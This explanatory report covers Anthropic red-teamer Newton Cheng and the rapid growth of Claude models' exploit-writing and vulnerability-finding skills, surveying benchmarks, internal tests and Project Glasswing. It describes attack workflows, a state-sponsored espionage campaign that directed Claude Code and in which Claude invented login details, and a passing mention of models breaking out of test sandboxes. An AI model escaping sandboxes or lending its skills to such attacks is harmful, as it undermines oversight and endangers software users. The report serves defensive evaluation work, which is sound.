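# Newton Cheng on how fast AI hacking skills are advancing

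## Who is Newton Cheng, and which claims are his?

Newton Cheng is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He leads cyber research on its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests Claude models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computers. His central claim about the pace of progress dates from May 22, 2026, when Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits "is a step-change over previous frontier ...". An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something an attacker wants, and a step-change is a jump rather than another small improvement. Anthropic had announced the model in April and given it only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill.

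The claim is fairly narrow: it concerns one model and one skill, writing exploits. Cheng and his co-authors say Mythos Preview can also find complex flaws, but in testing they worried most about its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete attack. It is harder to say how far this is Cheng's personal judgement, because he has said little in public under his name alone and some of what circulates as his view is company text.

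### His role and his team

Cheng leads the team's work on cyber misuse, according to *Newton Cheng*, his mentor profile at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. His interests are threat modelling (working out who might attack what, and by which route), more realistic tests of hacking ability, and the general science of measuring the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that Claude belongs to. In the May post, Cheng and colleagues explain that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, and they call for more tests from people who know the field well.

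The MATS profile was online by December 2025. Mark Sullivan gave Cheng the same title in April 2026, in Fast Company Middle East's *Did Anthropic just soft-launch the scariest AI model yet?*, and Cheng was still signing the team's posts in June. It is unclear whether he kept the job through the rest of 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the team's task is to stress-test AI systems, learn the full extent of what they can do now and anticipate what comes next. The team is part of the company's Policy organisation, according to the job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, and it writes partly for officials who make national security decisions. Hacking is only part of its work. In a March 2025 progress report, Anthropic described small trials of whether a Claude model helps novices with tasks related to biological weapons.

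The team is small, with 11 people under Logan Graham in December 2024, according to Sam Schechner's profile in the Wall Street Journal, and 15 in April 2026, according to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. Graham also spoke for the team in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), when Anthropic announced the model. Because reporters can go to Graham, Cheng has had less occasion to speak to them himself.

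### Whose words are they?

The Journal profile is the earliest public view of Cheng's work. It describes him running hacking tests on a new Claude model in October 2024, eighteen months before Mythos Preview, so he saw firsthand the progress he later wrote about. The profile is better evidence of what his job involved than of how fast he thought AI hacking skills were advancing.

It is safer to treat Cheng's press remarks of April 2026 as Anthropic's claim than as his own. Freiberger's Gadget Review article, *Anthropic Built an AI So Dangerous It Won't Let You Use It*, credits him with saying that Mythos Preview can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same words appear in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's unsigned April 7 announcement of a programme that gave selected organisations early access to the model for defence. The announcement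 applies them to "AI models" in general, with Mythos Preview as the proof, whereas Freiberger applies them to Mythos Preview alone. Cheng may have repeated the line to a reporter, or a press officer may have sent it out under his name.

In the other remark, Sullivan quotes Cheng as telling the technology site VentureBeat, "The fallout–for economies, public safety, and national security–could be severe." That sentence is also in the announcement, word for word. Sullivan reads meaning into Cheng's choice of "fallout", which suggests a particularly frightening kind of attack, but Cheng probably didn't choose the word. In the announcement, the sentence follows a warning that such abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, so "fallout" refers to what might follow from that spread. Cheng presumably agreed with the statement if he gave it to a reporter,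 but it adds nothing to what his employer had already published and contains no estimate of how fast the models are improving.

Cheng's name is also on at least three joint posts from 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 people in two blocks, each in alphabetical order, so Cheng's second place shows only that he belongs to the leading block of seven. If the team had 15 members that month, many of the 26 came from elsewhere in Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), the June post on flaws that vendors have already patched, has eight authors. It lists Xiao first and everyone else in alphabetical order, so Cheng's fourth place doesn't show his share of the work either.

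By the usual convention of technical papers, Cheng is the lead author of the May post, since he is listed first in a byline that is not alphabetical (Cheng, Lucas, Xiao, Carlini, Nasr). The post opens with the step-change claim. In June he put his name to it again, when Xiao and colleagues called Mythos Preview "a step change improvement in turning a crash into a full exploit". The claim is the closest thing in the public record to a personal verdict from Cheng on the pace of progress, but he shares it with his co-authors, and it appeared on the site of a company that sells access to the model.

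Other team posts do not carry his name. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) has the byline "Anthropic (with Pattern Labs)", after the outside firm that helped with the tests. *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) opens with an unnamed "we", and *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* (January 2026) presents its results as the work of Anthropic and a US national laboratory. As head of cyber research, Cheng very likely knew these results and may have produced some of them. The posts are good evidence of what his group had seen by a given date, but their sentences are not quotations from Cheng.

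### From a flaw to an attack

The terms "vulnerability", "zero-day" and "N-day" are easy to confuse, and they affect what the step-change claim covers. Suppose an office has a keypad lock on its front door, and the lock's software malfunctions when someone types far more digits than it was designed to handle. That defect is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day while the manufacturer does not know about it. Once the manufacturer has announced the defect and sent out corrected software, it is an N-day, and every office that has not installed the correction remains vulnerable. The correction also helps burglars, who can compare the old and new software to see what changed.

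Typing forty digits that make the keypad freeze is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and can be reached, but the door stays shut. An exploit is a set of forty digits that opens the lock. In software, opening the door usually means code execution, where the attacker's own instructions run on the target machine. A sandbox is a second locked door that stops a burglar who gets past the keypad from going beyond the lobby. A full attack is the whole burglary, from choosing the office to moving between rooms without setting off the alarm and leaving with the contents of the safe.

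In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, someone hides a string of characters, called the flag, in a computer, and the solver proves success by retrieving it. The harness is whatever the tester supplies or imposes, such as tools, instructions and a time limit.

In April, Carlini and colleagues began by testing whether Mythos Preview could find flaws. They put it in a container with no internet access, along with a program and its source code, gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability, and left it to experiment. To spread the search, they had the model rank the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting flaw, then set separate copies to work on different files, starting with the highest ranked. A final copy judged whether each report was real and important. They looked for zero-days, which are flaws nobody had found before,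 because the model might have memorised published flaws during training.

The June tests begin one stage later, because a patch already points to the flaw. Xiao and colleagues gave each model a published Firefox patch and asked for a proof of concept. They counted a success only if the model's file crashed the old version of the browser but not the patched one, which rules out crashes from unrelated bugs. They then gave the models those crashes and asked for exploits. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that Firefox's JavaScript sandbox should have made inaccessible.

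Cheng and colleagues point out that most earlier public tests stopped at the proof of concept, and their May post is mainly about two that go further. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. A program then checks the result for 16 abilities, which the researchers group into five tiers. The lower tiers test whether the model can reach the flaw, the upper tiers test whether it can get out of V8's sandbox, and the top tier tests whether it can run its own code throughout the V8 process. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but it gave the transcripts to the ExploitBench researchers, who verified the results, which is some protection against a company grading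 its own work.

ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, is broader. It has 898 patched flaws, including some in V8 and some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The model is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into code execution, then use that access to fetch a flag. The task works like a CTF, but uses real software instead of a purpose-built puzzle.

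ExploitBench and ExploitGym use quite different harnesses. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, and in one variant its harness prompts a model that stops early to keep going. ExploitGym allows two hours and in its basic form switches off defences such as the V8 sandbox. Success rates on the two therefore cannot be compared, and a model's score on either depends partly on the test conditions.

SCONE-bench, the third test in the May post, requires the model to both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. The model exploits a flaw by stealing the contract's funds in a simulation, and its score is the dollar value of what it takes. The score has no upper limit, which makes it convenient for measuring doubling times, but it depends on how much money was in each contract as well as on the model's skill.

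None of these tests measures a whole attack. Xiao and colleagues write that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources. But they argue that exploit writing has historically been the step with the greatest shortage of skilled people. If they are right, a jump in AI's ability to write exploits matters a great deal, even though it covers only one step of an attack.

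Most of the evidence on attacks across networks comes from work without Cheng's name on it. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that models with a special toolkit could succeed in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. The Claude 4 evaluations with Pattern Labs ranged from single CTF challenges to simulated networks. In the infrastructure project, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.

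Outside Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute has followed a similar path since 2023. Its tests have moved from questions in a chat window to CTF challenges to simulated attacks with many steps, according to its account of testing Mythos Preview, which OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reproduces in part. The institute called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", in a field that was already improving rapidly. But it also found that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports.

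## How much did Claude's hacking skill improve in 2024 and 2025?

Anthropic's post *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) called the previous year a "zero to one" moment for AI in cybersecurity. In capture-the-flag exercises, Claude went from high-school level to undergraduate level within a year. By autumn 2025 it could solve most tasks in a professional-level test, although it still struggled with long attacks across whole networks unless people or special software helped. Anthropic published these results as a company, so they show what Cheng's team measured but don't give his own conclusions.

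Part of the evidence for the March claim was InterCode, a public set of CTF puzzles from high-school competitions. Claude went from solving less than a quarter of them to nearly all in under a year. The team also built new challenges to rule out memorised answers, which made it confident that the improvement was real.

The team also tested Claude on Cybench, a harder public test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's latest model, solved about a third of the tasks within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. But Claude still lagged behind human experts. It had trouble with reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) and with exploring and breaking into networks. Anthropic concluded that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security.

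### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level CTF competitions. Each task is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. By comparison, InterCode's puzzles took its creators 3.5 minutes on average. In the first Cybench tests, each model had one attempt of at most 15 steps. Claude 3 Opus solved 10% of the tasks, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5%. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

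Scores rise with the number of attempts because a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 41% chance over five attempts and a 65% chance over ten. This scoring method is a reasonable way to measure the threat from an attacker who can keep trying, but it is less useful for judging whether a novice could rely on the model.

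Cybench scores are therefore comparable only when the number of attempts is the same, and the choice of tasks and the harness matter too. Zhang and colleagues measured 10% for Claude 3 Opus with a single attempt. Anthropic reported about 5%, presumably for the same model and apparently with five attempts, although more attempts should have raised the score.

Claude's progress was uneven when models were tested under the same conditions. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic compared it with an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 Cybench tasks at least once, and 3.5 Sonnet solved 14. On the team's other hacking challenges, 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, while 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 and 2.

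The later models improved much more. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reproduces the public Cybench leaderboard, where single-attempt scores rise from 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35% for Claude Sonnet 4, 38% for the larger Opus 4 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. The harness may have changed between entries, so the leaderboard is better evidence that Claude improved than of how much. When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 30 attempts at each task, both solved 22 of the 39.

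In early 2026, Cybench scores stopped distinguishing between Anthropic's best models. *Section 3*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists single-attempt scores on 35 of the Cybench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough about its strongest models.

### Attacks with many steps

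CTF puzzles are mostly self-contained, but an attacker inside a company's network has to move between machines. In June 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University published tests of six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. One network closely simulated the 2017 Equifax breach, a huge theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. The models had to get in, move from machine to machine and copy data out.

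Without help, no model completed an attack on any of the ten networks. The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which extracted a single file from one of them. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's broad decisions into exact commands, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others. The models of the time were apparently much better at planning an attack than at carrying it out.

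The toolkit also mattered more than the size of the model. In a later version of the study, *Incalmo* (2025), the researchers expanded the test to 40 networks and obtained critical assets in 37. With the toolkit, even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, succeeded in most of the networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Real networks would probably be harder to attack. Nobody was defending the ten simulated networks, the attacks used only known flaws, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Brian Singer, who led the research, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was unclear how well Incalmo would work on other networks.

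Anthropic had predicted in March that better models might make parts of such toolkits obsolete, and by autumn there was some sign of this. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic reran the network tests with an ordinary command line instead of Incalmo. At least one Claude model obtained a critical asset on four networks, but every model failed on five others. Anthropic called this a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to run attacks mostly on its own.

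In tests run with Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular, the Claude 4 models solved most of the easy tasks but no more than a third of the medium or hard ones. Each model had 30 attempts per task. Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy tasks, which should take a person less than an hour and a half, 5 of 15 medium tasks, which should take up to four hours, and 3 of 14 hard tasks. Sonnet 4 solved 21 easy, 2 medium and 2 hard tasks. These totals are sums of the category scores in Anthropic's system card. Opus 4 was the first Claude model to solve a network task without a toolkit.

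Irregular and Anthropic disagree about the size of the test. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports the same 31 and 25 successes, but out of 48 tasks, which gives success rates of 65% and 52%. Anthropic's categories add up to 58 tasks, which would lower the rates to 53% and 43%. The categories include Cybench tasks, so these results are not fully independent of the Cybench scores.

Irregular's most striking comparison comes from one task, which required finding a flaw in a website and then linking several steps to extract hidden information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts and Opus 4 in well over half. Irregular chose the task to illustrate progress, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Small setbacks could still derail the new models. Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that didn't exist, created the folder, and then dropped its plan to write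 the script.

### Competitions against people

In 2025, Anthropic also entered Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions designed mainly for humans. Two were Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) events, in which teams protect a network against live attackers. Anthropic reported these results:

| Competition | Date in 2025 | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western CCDC qualifier | February | 10th of 28 teams |
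| PicoCTF, for school students | March | 297th of 10,460 teams; 32 of 41 challenges |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans | March | 30th of 161 teams; 19 of 20 challenges |
| Western CCDC regional | March | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF | April | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | April | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb, for technology companies | June | 39th of about 180 teams; 15 of 30 challenges |

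Anthropic wrote that Claude often placed in the top 25% of competitors. By these placings, it did so in three of the seven competitions: PicoCTF, Hack The Box and Airbnb.

Claude's main strength was speed. In the Airbnb competition, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. In the Hack The Box competition, it might have placed 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams if the researcher in charge hadn't started it 32 minutes late.

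Claude scored nothing in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which attract some of the best competitors in the field. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's result there was not unusually poor.

Claude also failed in stranger ways. In one CCDC event, a server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged on. The text-based fish filled Claude's working memory, and after summarising what it had seen, Claude forgot that it was trying to log on. Keane Lucas, who entered Claude in the competitions, pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* that a human would have just stopped the animation. In the CCDC qualifier, Claude eventually drifted into what Anthropic called "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of defending the network.

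The competitions are useful for comparing Claude with people, but not for measuring how fast it improved, because the challenges, the opponents and Claude's tools changed between events. Lucas told Axios that "the pace is kind of ridiculous", referring to progress across the industry.

### What doubled in six months?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) makes the broadest claim about pace from this period, citing "systematic evaluations showing cyber capabilities doubling in six months". The figure comes from an October post, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025). It refers to the share of 37 Cybench tasks that Claude solved at least once in ten attempts, which rose from 35.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

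The comparison is fair because the tasks and the number of attempts were the same. The period was closer to seven months than six, by the count in Anthropic's system card. Scores also rose on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. The earlier model scored 14.5% and the later one 28.9%, according to leaderboard figures reprinted by Lorenz and Fritz.

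But it was the Cybench score that doubled, and Cybench measures only part of what "cyber capabilities" covers. Sonnet 4.5 still scored close to zero on the expert-level tasks that Anthropic had developed with Irregular, and specialists who tested the model thought it could not run advanced or mostly autonomous operations. The Cybench score also could not double again, because it was already above 50%. The doubling times that the team later calculated from simulated cryptocurrency thefts are a separate measurement.

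Some of the doubling may also reflect a decision to work on these skills, which is a reason not to treat it as a natural rate of progress. Anthropic wrote that Claude's earlier hacking skills were a by-product of building a generally useful assistant. For Sonnet 4.5, it assigned a small research team to improve the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploit writing, but finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

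The espionage campaign in the November post shows that attackers were using these abilities outside tests. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, including finding flaws, writing exploits and sorting stolen data.

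People still chose the targets, built the software framework that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points per attack. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

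## What could Claude do by 2026?

By April 2026, Claude could find serious flaws in heavily tested software and turn many of them into working exploits, mostly without human help. Exploit writing was the newer skill. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and in the company's tests that model almost never wrote an exploit by itself. A month later, Carlini and colleagues, including Cheng, reported that Mythos Preview could both find vulnerabilities and exploit them.

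### Finding flaws

Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which has a reputation as one of the most secure operating systems. The flaw would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic.

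These two flaws are better evidence of thoroughness than of danger. The first can crash a machine but doesn't give the attacker control of it, and Carlini and colleagues think the second would be hard to exploit.

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure.

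Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the top two ratings (called "serious" below). In April, outsiders had to take most of this on trust, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. The company published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will let readers confirm later that the reports existed in April, but not that they are correct.

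Better checks came in May, after Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. By May 22, human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were both real and serious. The reviewers therefore agreed with the model's severity ratings less often than in April, when contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The April sample may have included minor flaws, which would make the two figures hard to compare. If 62.4% of all 6,202 findings were real and serious, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

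After about a month, the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing had found even more in their own software, over 10,000 serious flaws in total. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

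Counts like these depend on effort as well as skill. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, so its partners could search on a scale few had tried before. Mozilla also used more than one model, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits "Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models" with the fixes. But Mozilla's engineers did notice a change in quality. Only a few months earlier, they write, open-source projects mostly knew AI bug reports as "unwanted slop", which took little effort to produce and a lot of time to check.

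### Finding outran fixing

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities to the maintainers of 281 projects, and it knew of patches for only 97 of them, or about 6%. Coopersmith (2026) shared these figures with a security mailing list the next day, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. He noted that "disclosed" on Anthropic's dashboard meant reported to maintainers, not made public.

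For serious flaws alone, the numbers fell at every stage:

| Serious open-source flaws, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that neither Anthropic nor the outside firms had checked. Some maintainers asked for reports straight away, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unvetted ones, about 70% of everything it had reported. The model rated 175 of those as serious.

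Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The 6% figure comes from early in the process, so the final share should be much higher.

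The delay also had a lot to do with who was fixing the flaws. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. They were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

By summer, there were signs that more fixes were reaching the public. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. CVEs are entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused much of the increase, although other models were also finding bugs by then.

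Anthropic responded by giving more defenders access. On June 2, 2026, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it promised to shift the project's support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. In October it moved Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply to use models with fewer restrictions.

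### Turning flaws into exploits

Mythos Preview improved on earlier Claude models much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. In one test, Carlini and colleagues asked models to exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and got partway there another 29 times. These figures count attempts, and more than one may have used the same flaw. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences.

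Another internal test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The team graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and got no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten of the roughly 7,000 targets, and those ten all had the latest patches installed.

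Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, went home, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. In another case, the model found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the new abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, further progress in ordinary programming would probably also improve a model's hacking skills, whether or not its developer intends this.

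### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

The April results came from Anthropic's own tests, so the two outside benchmarks in Cheng's May post are a useful check on them. In ExploitBench, each model had six trials at each of the 41 V8 flaws, three with the extra prompts to keep it working and three without.

Across both conditions, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard achieved it, on 2 flaws, and it needed a proprietary harness.

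The five tiers show where the other models stopped. Cheng and colleagues report that every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit inside V8's sandbox. The next step was to escape the sandbox, which only Mythos Preview could do reliably, in more than half of the cases. A test that stopped at the proof of concept would have shown much smaller differences between these models.

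Memorisation doesn't seem to explain at least one of the results, though it could explain others because the flaws came from a public collection of V8 exploits. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a 2023 flaw whose public exploits were unreliable. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, had once discussed the same technique with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on it. Reliability matters to real attackers, who may get only one attempt.

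Mythos Preview's success rate was lower on ExploitGym, where it exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks, about 17%. Opus 4.6 did so in 15, or just under 2%. Models sometimes captured the flag by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given. Including those cases, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 36, a ratio of about six to one instead of about ten to one.

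The stricter count better measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, although it relies on an AI judge to decide which flaw the model used. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the looser count better reflects the practical threat. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 in all three groups of targets: V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of open-source projects. It was one of only two models that could frequently exploit the kernel.

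Mythos Preview outperformed every other model that Cheng and colleagues compared, including on the smart-contract benchmark, but it still failed on most ExploitGym tasks, even with defences turned off.

### From patch to exploit

The June study of N-days was about how long defenders have after a patch is published before an attack becomes possible. Attackers have traditionally needed weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

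Xiao and colleagues, again including Cheng, tested six Claude models on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, giving each model three trials per patch. Opus 4.5 produced a proof of concept for 2 of the patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. In a separate test with 50 trials per patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

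They then tested 21 Windows kernel patches from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. These were harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to compare the compiled programs from before and after each patch, with the help of an automatic reconstruction of the code. The goal was privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

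Opus 4.8 was fairly close to Mythos Preview at producing proofs of concept, but far behind at producing exploits:

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox proofs of concept (18 patches) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows proofs of concept (21 patches) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows privilege escalations | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of a Windows exploit in several trials but could not join them. This is the skill that most worried Cheng and his co-authors in May, and the study's best support for their claim of a step change.

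Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla puts fixes in its public source code before it ships them to users, and for these patches the median wait was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had exploits more than two weeks before most users could install the fix. Mozilla now ships small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, but a week is still much longer than the 12 hours Mythos Preview needed.

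The published times make the model look somewhat faster than it is. They are the fastest of three trials for each flaw, and they apply only if an attacker works on all the patches at once. On Windows, they also exclude about two hours of automatic file preparation.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

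Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploits, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of them. Most of these proofs of concept are weak evidence against the ratings, since a crash is not an exploit. But the model gained full control through one flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest that ratings based on what human researchers can do may need to change.

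The tests left out much of what an attacker would face. The Firefox exploits ran against a standalone version of the JavaScript engine, not the full browser. The Windows exploits started from an existing account on the machine, and an attacker would first have to get that access. The study also covered only one step of a full attack. Xiao and colleagues ran the public models with Anthropic's safeguards off, so the same work would have been harder for ordinary customers.

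Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. That goes a little beyond their results, because the Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon, and specialists had built the harness and chosen the files each model received. The narrower conclusion that writing an exploit no longer has to take weeks once someone has set up the tools is well supported.

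### The newest models

Anthropic has since released stronger models than Mythos Preview. In June 2026, it launched Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 for general use. According to the models' system card, both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity.

The next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. It also did much better than Opus 5, from the company's main public line, on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the two older tests of Firefox 147 and open-source projects.

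Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On CVE Rediscovery, which presumably tests whether a model can find known flaws again, the score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, so the failure rate fell by about half. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but this score can't be fairly compared with Claude's because each company's models face different tasks.

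Opus 5.5 also did better than Mythos 5.1 on both tests when Anthropic switched off its safeguards, scoring 67.6% and 81.3%. On these measures at least, Anthropic's main public line had overtaken a Mythos model released only to vetted organisations.

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5.2 is another jump in writing exploits, because the two published scores are not on the same scale as ExploitBench or ExploitGym, and a model that is better at finding known flaws may not be much better at exploiting them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model was also less inclined to break out of sandboxes in controlled tests. This is a change in behavior and doesn't show that the model is less able to escape.

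Fable 5.2 is available to all users, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations that want the same model for advanced security work must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

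## Were the gains gradual or sudden?

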